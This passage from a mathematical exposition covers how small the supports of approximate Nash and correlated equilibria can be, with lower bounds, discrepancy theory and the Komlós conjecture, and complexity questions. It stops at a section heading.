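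In a well-supported ε-equilibrium with small ε, the hider never uses an action outside S. The searcher can choose the half of S where the hider is most likely to be, so the hider must keep the probability of every half close to 1/2. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou show that the hider's strategy must then be within total variation distance 8ε of the uniform distribution on S. Games with sufficiently different sets S therefore share no approximate equilibrium.

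For ℓ = 12, each player has 924 actions, and there are C(924, 12), or about 7.5 · 10^26, possible sets S. The uniform distributions on any two of them are at least 1/12 apart. At ε = 0.005, each strategy is within 0.04 of at most one of these distributions, so each of the 7.5 · 10^26 games needs its own candidate.

For larger games at a fixed ε, sets that differ in only a few places may share approximate equilibria, so the proof counts only sets that differ by more. The number of candidates must still be at least of order

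m^((0.8 − 68ε) · log₂ m).

The original exponent contains 34ε instead of 68ε because Daskalakis and Papadimitriou take payoffs from [−1,1]. The bound is useful only for ε below about 0.012. For a fixed ε in that range, both the bound and the number of k-uniform profiles, m^(O(log m/ε²)), are powers of m with an exponent proportional to log m. The lower bound lacks the factor 1/ε², so it does not rule out a much shorter list for very small ε.

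The bound also applies to algorithms that choose candidates at random. If no two of D games share an approximate equilibrium, any probability distribution over candidates succeeds with probability at most 1/D in at least one of the games. An oblivious algorithm therefore needs at least D tries on average for that game.

The bound limits the search method and does not show that the games are difficult. An algorithm that reads the payoffs can delete every action outside S, because each such action always gives the hider a lower payoff than any hiding place. In the remaining game, the two players' payoffs always add to 3/2, so linear programming solves it in polynomial time. *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash* (2018) extends the lower bound to algorithms that make some use of the payoffs. These algorithms can first solve a convex relaxation of the equilibrium problem, an easier version with looser constraints,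 then choose candidates using only that solution and test them on the game.

Using the payoffs is known to reduce the search in anonymous games. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou study games with two actions and three types of player, where payoffs depend on how many players of each type choose each action. They construct 2^(Ω(ε^(−1/3))) games, no two of which share an approximate equilibrium, even if we reassign its strategies among the players. An oblivious algorithm that is polynomial in n must therefore take time exponential in at least (1/ε)^(1/3).

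Their non-oblivious algorithm needs only

(1/ε)^(O(log²(1/ε)))

steps, multiplied by a polynomial in n. It lists possible values for the sums of the players' probabilities, of their squares, and of higher powers up to about log(1/ε). For each list of values, it uses the payoffs to work out which strategies each player could be using, and then looks for a combination of these strategies that produces the listed sums.

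## Whether the bound must grow with the number of players

The logarithm of m in the sampling bound is necessary when there are few players, but nobody knows whether the logarithm of n is necessary. With two actions per player, every k above 2 ln(4n)/ε² is enough. This bound grows without limit as the number of players increases, but no one has found games for which the smallest sufficient k also does.

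Babichenko and Peretz ask whether there is a number k(ε), depending only on ε, such that every two-action game, however many players it has, has an ε-equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions with denominators of at most k(ε). They also ask whether there is an ε such that, for every n and m, some game with n players and m actions per player requires denominators of order log n + log m. The answer to both questions could be no, for example if the necessary denominator grew like √(log n).

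Parts of the first question are easy. If ε is at least 1/2, then k = 2 is enough for any number of players, because when everyone tosses a fair coin, each player chooses their better action half the time and can gain at most 1/2 by always choosing it. For smaller errors, a k that does not depend on the number of players is also enough for graphical games with a fixed number of neighbours d, where rounding works with k ≥ d/ε, and for anonymous games. A counterexample would need players whose payoffs depend on many others, and on who chooses each action rather than only how many do.

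If k did not have to grow with the number of players, the search would take polynomial time for any fixed ε. The grid for a two-action game has fewer than N^(log₂(k+1)) profiles, so the exponent would depend only on ε. The improvement would be small for any realistic game, because the exponent already grows very slowly. For ε = 0.5, the sampling bound gives an exponent of 5.2 for 20 players and 6.9 for a million.

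Better estimates of the sampling error cannot settle whether the bound must grow with the number of players. Babichenko and colleagues show that a random sample from an equilibrium needs on the order of log n draws per player to be an ε-equilibrium with probability close to 1. Suppose 500 pairs play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, everyone tosses a fair coin. If each player's list consists of five such tosses, on average about 62 of the 1,000 lists will contain only one action, and a single such list rules out a 0.1-equilibrium. But if every player's list contains each action once, the lists reproduce the equilibrium exactly. Good short lists may therefore exist even when random draws almost never produce them.

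### Allowing a few exceptions

For weak equilibria, where a fraction δ of the players may be further than ε from a best reply, Arieli and Babichenko prove that the number of players doesn't matter. Every game with n players and m actions has a k-uniform weak equilibrium for every

k ≥ 32(ln 8 + ln m − ln ε − ln δ)/ε².

The proof draws k actions from each player's strategy in an exact equilibrium x, as before, and calls the resulting profile x′. The concentration inequality for many players, in the weaker form that Arieli and Babichenko use, gives

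P( |uᵢ(a, x′₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)| ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ (8/ε) · e^(−kε²/32)

for each player i and action a. Now consider one player at a time. The probability that any of this player's m payoffs is off by ε/2 or more is at most

(8m/ε) · e^(−kε²/32),

and the condition on k makes this at most δ. The expected share of players with an inaccurate payoff is therefore also at most δ, whether or not their errors are independent. Some set of lists must do at least as well as the average, so it leaves at most a fraction δ of the players with an inaccurate payoff. For everyone else, the usual best-reply argument applies, and every action on their list is within ε of the best reply.

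The proof for ordinary equilibria adds up the failure probabilities of all nm payoffs, because a single inaccurate payoff could keep the profile from being an approximate equilibrium. Here we add up only the m failure probabilities for each player and then average over the players, so n cancels.

With the sharper inequality from the convexity argument, k ≥ 2 ln(2m/δ)/ε² is enough. For two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this gives k = 1,199, compared with 30,978 for the published bound. The sampling bound for an ordinary 0.1-equilibrium with 100 players is also 1,199. The two bounds match because a weak equilibrium with fewer than 1/δ players allows no exceptions. If δ is set just below 1/n, the bound again grows with the logarithm of n.

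The running time is polynomial because, by the tally bound, the grid has fewer than N^(m·log₂(k+1)) profiles, and this exponent is constant for fixed m, ε and δ. The exponent can still be large. In the two-action example with k = 1,199, even the exact number of profiles may be as high as about N^10.2.

This is polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, which is exponential in n. Many games with large n have much shorter descriptions, and the guarantee is of little use for those. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some constants ε and δ, finding a weak equilibrium is PPAD-hard in two-action games with short descriptions. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for sparse networks in which each player's payoff depends on at most two others and the number of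 actions is fixed. These algorithms satisfy all but a small fraction of the players. Deng and colleagues cite a hardness result for weak equilibria in networks with three neighbours per player, but it rests on an unproved conjecture about PPAD.

The theorem also doesn't limit which players are the exceptions or how much they could gain. If the outcome depends on one important player, that player may be able to gain 1 by deviating from a weak equilibrium.

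### Grid points next to the equilibrium

In the two-action game of Arieli and Babichenko mentioned earlier, rounding each probability in the exact equilibrium to one of its two neighbouring grid points cannot satisfy the remaining players when k is below √(log n)/8, whichever points are chosen.

In their game, b pairs of players play matching pennies. Each group of b of these 2b players also has an observer, who chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 0.5 and a bet. The bet pays 1 if the number of players in the group who choose their first action is within √b of b/2, and 0 otherwise. The observers' choices don't affect anyone else's payoff.

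In the only exact equilibrium, the matching-pennies players toss fair coins. The number of players in a group who choose their first action then has a standard deviation of √b/2, so the winning range extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean. The bet wins about 95% of the time, and every observer makes it.

Now let k be odd, so that 1/2 is not on the grid. The nearest grid points, (k − 1)/(2k) and (k + 1)/(2k), differ from 1/2 by 1/(2k). At least b of the 2b matching-pennies players must play their first action with probabilities on the same side of 1/2, and one observer watches a group of b such players. The expected number of first actions in that group differs from b/2 by at least b/(2k), which is at least 2√b if k is at most √b/4. The bet then wins only if the actual number differs from its expected value by at least √b. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability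 at most e^(−2), or about 0.135.

At any grid point next to the equilibrium, this observer bets with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For k ≥ 3, the observer would gain at least (2/3) · (0.5 − 0.135), or about 0.24, by always taking the certain 0.5 instead, so the profile is not a 0.1-equilibrium. For k = 1, all strategies are pure, and matching pennies has no pure approximate equilibrium. For even k, slightly different payoffs again put the exact equilibrium midway between two grid points. The game has at most 2^(2b) players, so every k below √(log₂ n)/8 is also below √b/4.

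The number of observers is enormous even for small k. With b = 784 and k = 7, there are about 2 · 10^470. If all 784 members of a group choose their first action with probability 4/7, the expected number who do so is 448. The bet wins only if the actual number is between 364 and 420, which happens about 2% of the time.

But the same game has a 0.1-equilibrium elsewhere on the grid with k = 7. The matching-pennies players stay at 3/7 or 4/7, where none of them can gain more than 0.082, and each observer chooses the option with the higher payoff. Observers for whom the bet is now worse switch to the certain 0.5, which affects no other player. This works for any number of pairs, so the game does not show that the bound must grow with the number of players. It shows only that an approximate equilibrium on a coarse grid may have to lie far from the exact one, with some players choosing the opposite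 pure strategy.

The game also shows how small a relaxation a weak equilibrium needs. Suppose half of the matching-pennies players move to 3/7 and the other half to 4/7. An observer's bet becomes bad only if roughly three quarters or more of the group they watch moved in the same direction, which is true for fewer than one observer in 10^42.

### Majority games

Nearby grid points may work in some games even if they fail in others. Arieli and Babichenko found a class of games for which the question of whether nearby grid points work is equivalent to a famous problem about balancing sets, which was open when they wrote.

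They call these games majority matching-pennies games. A table of zeros and ones defines each game, with a row player for every row and a column player for every column. A 1 links the row player and the column player whose lines cross there. Everyone chooses +1 or −1. A row player wins by choosing the same sign as the majority of the column players linked to them, and a column player wins by choosing the opposite sign to the majority of their linked row players. A win pays 1, a loss 0 and a tied majority 1/2. (Arieli and Babichenko pay 1, −1 and 0, so their errors are twice as large as those given here.)

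If every player tosses a fair coin, each majority is equally likely to be positive or negative, so this is an exact equilibrium. When k is odd, the closest a player can come to a fair coin is to choose +1 with probability (k + 1)/(2k) or (k − 1)/(2k). These small biases add up if many players linked to the same player lean in the same direction. Suppose k = 23 and a row player is linked to 10,000 column players who all lean towards +1. The expected sum of their signs is 10,000/23, or about 435, with a standard deviation of about 100. The majority is then almost certainly positive, and the row player can gain about 1/2 by always choosing +1.

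The players therefore have to lean in directions that nearly cancel in every row and every column at once. This is a problem in discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly objects can be divided between two groups. In 1981, Beck and Fiala proved that if no element belongs to more than t sets in a collection, then the elements can be labeled +1 and −1 so that the labels in every set add up to at most 2t − 1 in absolute value, no matter how many sets and elements there are. They conjectured that this bound can be improved to a constant times √t.

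The equivalence concerns tables in which the number of ones in any row or column is at most α times the number in any other. Let t be the number of ones in one of the rows. The two statements are:

- **Balanced signs.** There is a constant C such that every table of this kind has column signs for which the sum in every row is at most C√t in absolute value.
- **Nearby equilibria.** There is a k, depending only on α, such that every game of this kind has a 0.2-equilibrium in which all the players use one of the two strategies closest to a fair coin.

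### From signs to equilibria and back

Suppose first that balanced signs exist, and let k be an odd number that is at least 3αC. Each column player chooses their own sign with higher probability than the opposite sign, so that the expected value of their choice is +1/k or −1/k. Swapping the roles of rows and columns gives another set of balanced signs, which the row players use.

Consider a row player with r links, and let S be the sum of the linked column players' choices. The expected value of S is at most C√t/k in absolute value. Each choice has variance 1 − 1/k², so the standard deviation of S is close to √r, which is at least √(t/α). The expected value is therefore at most about a third of a standard deviation from 0.

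Here the proof uses the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent terms of similar size is approximately normal. A normal variable whose mean is a third of a standard deviation above 0 is positive with probability 0.63. The payoffs of the player's two actions therefore differ by at most about 0.26. Since the player already chooses the better action almost half the time, always choosing it gains a little over half of that difference, which is less than 0.2. The same argument works for column players.

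The normal approximation requires large t. If t is small, each player has few opponents and the rounding bound applies, with k proportional to αt. The larger of the two values of k covers all games with the same α.

Now suppose that nearby equilibria exist and k is at least 5. We take such a 0.2-equilibrium and give each column the sign its player leans towards. Every row player chooses each action with probability at least 0.4, so the payoffs of the two actions differ by at most 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Otherwise, the player could gain more than 0.2 by switching to the better action. Therefore the sum S is at most 0 with probability at least 1/4, and at least 0 with probability at least 1/4.

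Arieli and Babichenko use the central limit theorem again here. The standard deviation of S is at most √(αt). If the expected value of S were larger than √(αt), it would be more than one standard deviation above 0, and S would be 0 or less with probability at most about 0.16. This contradicts the bound of 1/4, so the expected value is at most √(αt), and likewise at least −√(αt). The expected value equals the sum of the signs in the row divided by k, so the signs add up to at most k√(αt) in absolute value, which is a constant times √t.

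This second use isn't essential. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, gives 2k√(αt) instead.

When Arieli and Babichenko published this result, they took it as a sign that the general question would be difficult. Row and column players have opposing interests in majority games, so Arieli and Babichenko expected any approximate equilibrium on the grid to be close to the exact one. If so, proving in general that a fixed k is enough might have required solving the balanced Beck–Fiala problem.

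### The Komlós theorem

That problem has since been solved by proving a stronger conjecture, which Komlós made in the early 1980s. He conjectured that any number of vectors of length at most 1, in any dimension, can be given signs so that every coordinate of the signed sum is at most a universal constant C in absolute value. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós Conjecture Slowly*, explains why this implies Beck and Fiala's conjecture. Each element gets a vector with 1/√t in the coordinate of every set that contains it and 0 elsewhere. The element belongs to at most t sets, so its vector has length at most 1. The theorem then gives signs whose sum over each set is at most C√t in absolute value.

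For 27 years, the best bound was Banaszczyk's, which grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of vectors. In September 2026, Guo, Fang and Lu proved the conjecture with C = 3√(2π), or about 7.52, in *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation*. An AI system, the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent, discovered the proof. Altschuler (2026) points out in *Improved Algorithms for Beck-Fiala with Bounded Sets* that the proof settles Beck and Fiala's problem with no restriction on the sizes of the sets. The version with balanced tables follows immediately.

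The original proof uses a lot of convex geometry. Within weeks, Karingula and Lovett (2026) gave a short proof with C = 36 in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture*. They start with a probability distribution on the cube whose coordinates run from −6 to 6. The distribution has mean 0 and is so smooth that, after a shift by any of the given vectors, at least two thirds of its mass still overlaps the original.

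For each vector v, the proof averages two copies of the current distribution, one moved by v/2 and the other by −v/2. Where the copies overlap, some of the probability could have come from either. The proof marks this part, which is at least a third of the total, as free and the rest as fixed. The marks become an extra coordinate, whose average stays the same while the proof deals with the other vectors.

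After doing this for every vector, they undo the steps in reverse order. Undoing the step for v sends all the probability back by v/2 in one direction or the other:

- The fixed part has a weight of at most 2/3, so it moves the mean by at most v/3 either way.
- The free part has a weight of at least 1/3. By dividing it between the two directions, one can move the mean by any amount up to v/6 either way.

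The two parts together can always move the mean by exactly v/6 in one of the two directions, and that direction determines the sign of v. At the end, all the probability is back inside the cube, and so is its mean. The mean is one sixth of the signed sum, so no coordinate of the sum exceeds 36. Dahia has since formalised this proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

Akbas and Sra lowered the constant to 6.9013 in *Tighter Bounds on Komlós Discrepancy* (2026). According to Hollom, the best lower bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

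### What this means for games

Both statements in the equivalence are now theorems, so every majority game with a balanced table has an approximate equilibrium right next to the exact one, on a grid that doesn't depend on the number of players. For large t, the constant of Guo and colleagues makes each player's possible gain at most about

C√α/(k√(2π)) = 3√α/k.

If all the rows and columns have the same number of ones, k = 31 is therefore enough for an error of about 0.1.

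The Komlós theorem also applies to much less regular games. It is enough that the numbers of links of any two linked players differ by at most a factor of α, so players in distant parts of the network may have very different numbers of links. Each column player gets a vector with 1/√(αr) in the coordinate of every linked row player, where r is that row player's number of links, and 0 elsewhere. These vectors have length at most 1, so some choice of signs keeps the sum in every row below C√(αr). This is again small compared with k times the standard deviation √r, so the earlier argument still works.

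The theorem makes a difference only in extremely large games. If we choose the signs at random, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a row with r ones has a sum of C√r or more by 2e^(−C²/2). For C = 3√(2π), this is about 10^(−12), so random signs do as well as the theorem for up to about 950 billion rows. Beyond that, the bound for random signs grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of rows, while the theorem's bound stays fixed.

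Guo and colleagues followed their existence proof with *Vector Balancing in Polynomial Time* (2026), which gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for finding the signs, with a constant bound. Akbas and Sra have a faster algorithm with C = 37.54. With the signs it finds, a majority game needs a k about five times as large as the one Guo and colleagues' best existence proof gives.

Strictly speaking, none of this answers Babichenko and Peretz's question, even for majority games, where the answer was already clear. The fair coin is on the grid for every even k, so k = 2 gives an exact equilibrium. The theorem also shows that a grid without the fair coin works nearly as well.

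The guarantee that every group's signs add up to at most C√t doesn't help in the observer game either. Each matching-pennies player belongs to half of all the observed groups, so t is about 10^470 when b = 784, and the guarantee is trivial because no sum over a group can exceed 784. Whatever signs one chooses, some group consists entirely of players who lean the same way. And in a general two-action game, a player's payoff may depend on the others' actions in ways unrelated to majorities or sums.

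The general question appears to have no published answer as of December 2026. To prove that a fixed k is enough, one would have to find approximate equilibria that may be far from any exact one. Disproving it would require games in which no point of a coarse grid is an approximate equilibrium, even if the point is far from every exact one. The observer game is not such a counterexample, because its disappointed observers can switch strategies without affecting anyone else. In a counterexample, their switches would have to make other players switch in turn, without ever settling. For correlated equilibria, Arieli and Babichenko found games that require a support of order log n.

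## Support size of correlated equilibria

In a correlated equilibrium, the players need not randomise independently, because a mediator draws an action profile from a joint distribution and privately recommends to each player their part of it. A switching rule assigns an action to each possible recommendation. The distribution is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε on average by using a switching rule. It is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε on average by ignoring the recommendations and always playing the same action. The coarse condition is weaker because it covers only m of each player's m^m switching rules, one for each fixed action.

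Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which a player's recommendation gives no information about the other players' recommendations. Correlation also allows outcomes that independent play cannot produce. For example, the two friends choosing a restaurant can toss one coin and both follow it. Each friend's expected payoff on the [0,1] scale is then 0.75, compared with 1/3 when they randomise separately, and neither gains by going to the other restaurant alone.

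The support of a joint distribution is the set of action profiles with positive probability. If n players each use s actions independently, the support has s^n profiles, but a mediator may need far fewer. For example, in the circular game with 101 actions, a mediator can pick an action at random and recommend it to both players, who then always tie and earn 1/2. A player who commits to any fixed action instead also earns 1/2 on average, so this is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. It is far from a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "20" knows that the opponent will play 20 and can win with 19.

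| Profiles in the circular game | Exact | Error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | 101 needed | 5 are enough |
| Correlated equilibrium | 10,201 needed | 25 are enough |

The right-hand column uses the actions 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. In the coarse version the mediator recommends the same action to both players, and in the other version it draws their two actions independently. The exact numbers follow because the game is zero-sum apart from a constant. In such a game, each player's overall mix of actions must be optimal at a coarse correlated equilibrium. At a correlated equilibrium, the opponent's mix must also be optimal given any recommendation a player receives. The only optimal strategy here is uniform, so all 101² pairs of actions must occur at a correlated equilibrium.

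### Exact solutions

For a game written out in full, linear programming finds an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. The unknowns are the m^n profile probabilities. For each player and each pair of actions a and b, one linear inequality ensures that the player cannot gain by playing b whenever the mediator recommends a. This method needs no candidate set, so the reason to look for small supports is simplicity. People are more likely to follow a plan with a few possible outcomes than one with billions.

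If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Germano and Lugosi used this in 2007 to show that every game with n players and m actions each has an exact correlated equilibrium that puts positive probability on at most nm(m − 1) + 1 profiles. The same argument gives a bound of nm + 1 for coarse correlated equilibria. For ten players with ten actions each, the bounds are 901 and 101, out of ten billion profiles.

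Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, show that the support of an exact correlated equilibrium must sometimes grow with the number of players. In their example, b pairs of players play separate games, and in any equilibrium the first player of pair i chooses the first action with probability 2^(−i). Each of these b probabilities is a sum of profile probabilities, and producing all of them takes at least b profiles. The paper also proves that finding the exact correlated equilibrium with the smallest support is NP-hard, even for two-player zero-sum games.

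### Sampling whole profiles

Allowing an error reduces the support from polynomial to logarithmic size in the coarse case. Start from an exact coarse correlated equilibrium, draw k profiles from it independently, and let the mediator choose evenly among them. For a player i and a fixed action j, the gain from playing j instead of the recommendation is a number between −1 and 1 in each profile, with an expected value of at most 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average gain over the k draws reaches ε with probability at most

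e^(−kε²/2).

There are nm combinations of a player and a fixed action, so if

k > 2(ln m + ln n)/ε²,

some list of k profiles keeps every gain below ε. The proof is simpler than for Nash equilibria because each draw is a complete profile. We never have to combine separate lists, so no two terms share a draw.

For 100 players with 100 actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,843 profiles, compared with 10,001 for an exact solution. At this ε, sampling gives a smaller bound than the exact one only when nm exceeds about 1,460.

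Hart and Nisan (2013), in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, prove the two-action case differently. They use a zero-sum game in which one player picks a profile and the opponent picks one of the 2n equilibrium conditions to test it against. An ε-optimal strategy for the first player is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, so Lipton and Young's theorem bounds the support such a strategy needs. With two actions, the difference between the coarse and full conditions hardly matters, because the only extra switching rule reverses every recommendation, and its gain is the sum of the gains from the two fixed actions.

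### Too many switching rules

With more actions, the same proof gives a much worse bound for correlated equilibria. It has to control n·m^m gains instead of nm, which requires

k > 2(m ln m + ln n)/ε².

One could avoid the problem by weakening the definition to limit only the gain from deviating from each recommendation separately. Exact equilibria stay the same, but for a fixed ε and many actions the condition rules out almost nothing. If the mediator picks one of ten actions at random and recommends it to everyone, each recommendation has probability 0.1, so deviating from one of them gains at most 0.1, whatever the payoffs are.

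Sampling from a correlated equilibrium can require the factor m, as an example from Babichenko and colleagues shows. They consider matching pennies in which each player also names one of L labels that don't affect the payoffs. In one exact correlated equilibrium, the mediator gives both players the same random label and tosses a separate fair coin to choose each player's action. After L draws, about 37% of the labels have appeared exactly once. A player who hears such a label knows which action the opponent will play. In each of these draws the loser could have won, so at least one player can gain about 0.18 on average. The number of draws must therefore grow in proportion to L for the sample to be a good approximation.

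The labels also make correlated equilibria hard to recognise from observed play. Until a label repeats, the data look the same as data from a distribution in which each label always comes with the same pair of actions, where the loser could have won by choosing a different action. Babichenko and colleagues conclude that any reliable test in two-player games needs at least √(m/2) observations. For a Nash equilibrium, on the order of log m observations are enough.

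Their way around the m^m rules is to choose carefully which equilibrium to sample. They start with an ε/2-Nash equilibrium in which each player uses at most b actions. Its recommendations are independent, so no switching rule gains more than ε/2. The mediator never recommends anything outside the short lists, which leaves only m^b switching rules per player to check. If we now draw k profiles from this equilibrium, a given rule's average gain reaches ε with probability at most e^(−kε²/8), and so it is enough that

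k > 8(b ln m + ln n)/ε².

With the b from Babichenko and Peretz's theorem, the published bound is 264 ln(m) · ln(16mn/ε)/ε⁴. The convexity argument allows a smaller b, just above 8 ln(2mn)/ε², and reduces the constant 264 to about 64. For ten players with a million actions each and ε = 0.5, the smaller b gives the last row of this table:

| Method | Profiles |
|---|---|
| Coarse: sample profiles | 129 |
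| Correlated: sample any exact correlated equilibrium | 110 million |
| Correlated: independent short lists for all players | 2 · 10^21 |
| Correlated: short lists, then sample profiles from them | 238,000 |

The second round of sampling is useful only with three or more players. With two players, each short list needs about 2 ln(2m)/ε² places, so there are only about 4 ln²(2m)/ε⁴ combinations even without the second round.

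### The parity game

In 2013 Babichenko and colleagues asked whether these supports have to grow with the number of players. Arieli and Babichenko proved that the supports do have to grow, using a game they first posted in January 2017.

In this game, a code is a string of r binary digits, and codes are added digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Each player has a non-zero code s and a set V of winning codes that contains exactly one of x and x + s for every code x. There is one player for each possible pair (s, V). Each player chooses whether to press a button, and T is the sum of the codes s of the players who press. A player gets 1 if T is in their V and 0 otherwise.

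If a player with code s changes their action, the total changes from T to T + s, which reverses whether they win. So exactly one of the player's two actions wins, whatever the others do. One of the two fixed actions therefore wins at least half the time, so every player must win with probability at least 1/2 − ε at an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium.

Suppose r = 3 and the mediator uses only two profiles, with totals 000 and 011. One player has the code 001 and a winning set that contains 001 and 010 but neither 000 nor 011. This player always loses and would always win by doing the opposite.

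In general, suppose the mediator uses at most a quarter as many profiles as there are codes. The totals of these profiles then cover at most a quarter of the codes. For any total x and a random code s, the sum x + s is outside this set of totals with probability at least 3/4. Hence there is a fixed s for which x + s is outside the set with probability at least 3/4 when x is the total of the profile the mediator draws. Among the players with that s, one has a winning set that leaves out x whenever x + s is outside the set of totals, so this player wins at most a quarter of the time. The distribution is therefore not an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium for any ε below 1/4.

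The number of players is

n = (2^r − 1) · 2^(2^(r−1)),

so 2^r is at least log₂ n, and the support must have more than (log₂ n)/4 profiles. With r = 5 there are about two million players, who need at least nine profiles. The sampling bound for this game is 529 at ε = 0.24. Both numbers grow like log n.

The corresponding question about Nash equilibria is still open. The parity game does not answer it, because the players are at an exact Nash equilibrium with k = 2 when they all toss fair coins, even though the joint distribution covers all 2^n profiles. The result for the parity game also depends on satisfying every player. Arieli and Babichenko show that if a fraction δ of the players may be exceptions, 2(m ln m + ln(1/δ))/ε² profiles are enough for any n.

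### How fast players can learn

After t rounds of a repeated game, the record of play contains at most t different profiles. Therefore, in the parity game, no learning process can make this record an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in fewer than about (log₂ n)/4 rounds. This limit was previously known only for processes that minimise regret, which is how much better a player would have done with another action.

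Hart and Nisan cite a result of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi that, in two-action games, those processes succeed within 16 ln(4n)/ε² rounds with probability at least 1/2. For a fixed error ε, no method is faster by more than a constant factor. With 100 players and ε = 0.1, the bound is 9,587 rounds. The players need to look up about two million payoffs in that time, while the full payoff table has more than 10^32 entries.

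### A sharper bound for small errors

The parity game's bound does not increase as ε falls. A theorem of Balko and Čížek does include ε. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, report that for every ε below 1/2 there are two-action games with arbitrarily many players in which a k-uniform ε-coarse correlated equilibrium requires

k ≥ C · log n/(ε² log(1/ε)),

where C is a positive constant. Apart from the factor log(1/ε), this matches the sampling bound.

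Their game has n = s(s − 1) players in s groups of s − 1, and each player chooses +1 or −1. For each pair of groups, one player from each plays a version of matching pennies in which one wins if the product of all the choices in the two groups is +1, and the other wins if it is −1. Either player can reverse the product, so at an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium its average must lie between −2ε and 2ε.

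Multiplying the choices of a group's members in each of the k profiles gives a list of k signs for that group. Any two of these s lists must agree in close to half of their places. At ε = 0 the lists would be perpendicular vectors, so k must be at least s, or roughly √n. For larger errors, counting how many well-separated lists of length k can exist shows that k must be at least of order log s. The factor 1/(ε² log(1/ε)) comes from a stronger bound, for which Balko and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by Alon, Goldreich, Håstad and Peralta.

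Bolzano, a system in which several language models propose proofs and another checks them, found the argument in four rounds after a human researcher suggested a direction. It settled the dependence on n in the first round and worked on the dependence on ε in the other three. Arieli and Babichenko had already settled the 2013 question nine years earlier, but Balko and colleagues do not cite them, describe the question as open, and present their own result as the answer. Only the dependence on ε is new in the 2026 result.

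### Two players: correlation saves nothing

For two players, it remained open whether correlation could reduce the log² m/ε⁴ profiles produced by two independent short lists. The best lower bound was of order log m/ε², which follows from Klein and Young's theorem because each player's overall mix of actions in a zero-sum game must be nearly optimal. A mediator might have been able to pair up the entries of two lists of length k, so that k profiles replaced all k² combinations. This works for coarse correlated equilibria, as in the circular game.

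Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, proved that approximate correlated equilibria need a support of order log² m/ε⁴ in the worst case, even in zero-sum games. The argument is simpler for exact equilibria. If the sparsest optimal strategies of the two players in a zero-sum game have r₁ and r₂ actions, the mediator must recommend at least r₂ different actions to player 2. Given each of these recommendations, player 1's conditional mix must be optimal and so has at least r₁ actions. The support therefore contains at least r₁r₂ profiles, as many as the two sparsest strategies produce when played independently.

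For approximate equilibria, Soleymani and colleagues use the coin-toss games from the lower bounds on Nash supports. Suppose the mediator chooses uniformly among the pairs in a block of r rows and c columns. After any recommendation, player 1 faces an opponent who is equally likely to play any of c actions. By Klein and Young's argument, the best of player 1's m actions then wins with probability about 1/2 + √((log m)/c). Similarly, player 2 can win with probability about 1/2 + √((log m)/r). Since the players' payoffs add up to 1, their possible gains from deviating total at least √((log m)/c) + √((log m)/r), up to constant factors. To keep both gains below ε, r and c must each be at least of order (log m)/ε², so rc must be at least of order (log² m)/ε⁴.

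The full proof has to cover every joint distribution, including very uneven ones. For each row of the probability table, it adds the p largest entries to √p times the Euclidean length of the rest, with p proportional to log m. Up to a constant factor, some action of player 1 has at least this much advantage against the row. The random signs have a chance of about 2^(−p) of making an action win against all p of the likeliest replies, and there are enough actions for one to succeed. The same holds for columns and player 2. An inequality due to Blei then shows that no arrangement of k profiles can keep all the rows and columns well spread at once. Some player can always gain at least a constant times

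min(1, √(log m)/k^(1/4)).

The proof needs a single random game in which no sparse distribution is an approximate correlated equilibrium, and its argument works for supports of up to √m profiles. The theorem therefore applies only when ε is above a constant times √(log m)/m^(1/8). Even if the constant were 1, this threshold would be about 0.66 for a million actions, so the theorem describes how supports grow in very large games.

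Players can also take longer to learn a correlated equilibrium than a coarse correlated one. In two-player games, a record of play can become an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after about log m/ε² rounds, but an approximate correlated equilibrium takes at least the square of that number in the worst case. With many players, the exact order is still unclear, because the upper bound for correlated equilibria contains the product log m · log n, while the lower bounds give only log² m and log n separately.

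## Whether any algorithm can beat exhaustive search

The size of the smallest possible candidate set does not determine how fast the best algorithm can run. Linear programming, for example, solves zero-sum games in polynomial time even when all their approximate equilibria have large supports.

Nobody has proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a general two-player game takes more than polynomial time. Since an ε-equilibrium is easy to check, such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The known lower bounds on running time instead rest on the unproved assumption that some other problem is as hard as it seems. Under that assumption, no algorithm can find ε-equilibria much faster than exhaustive search.

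### The end of a line

The other problem is usually end-of-line. It concerns an enormous network of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. The network is described by two short programs, one that computes the next point after any given point and one that computes the previous point. Given one point with an arrow out but none in, the task is to find another point where a line starts or stops.

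There must be another end, because the line from the known point cannot go on forever, and it cannot run into itself without giving some point two incoming arrows. But following the line may take exponentially many steps, and no known method is much faster on all networks.

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to end-of-line in polynomial time. Finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in this class, and so is finding an ε-equilibrium when ε shrinks like a fixed power of 1/m.

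For a fixed ε, the problem is probably not PPAD-complete. Exhaustive search solves it in quasi-polynomial time, so if it were PPAD-complete, every problem in PPAD would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Proving that a fixed error still requires more than polynomial time takes a more precise assumption about how long end-of-line takes to solve.

### Two exponential time hypotheses

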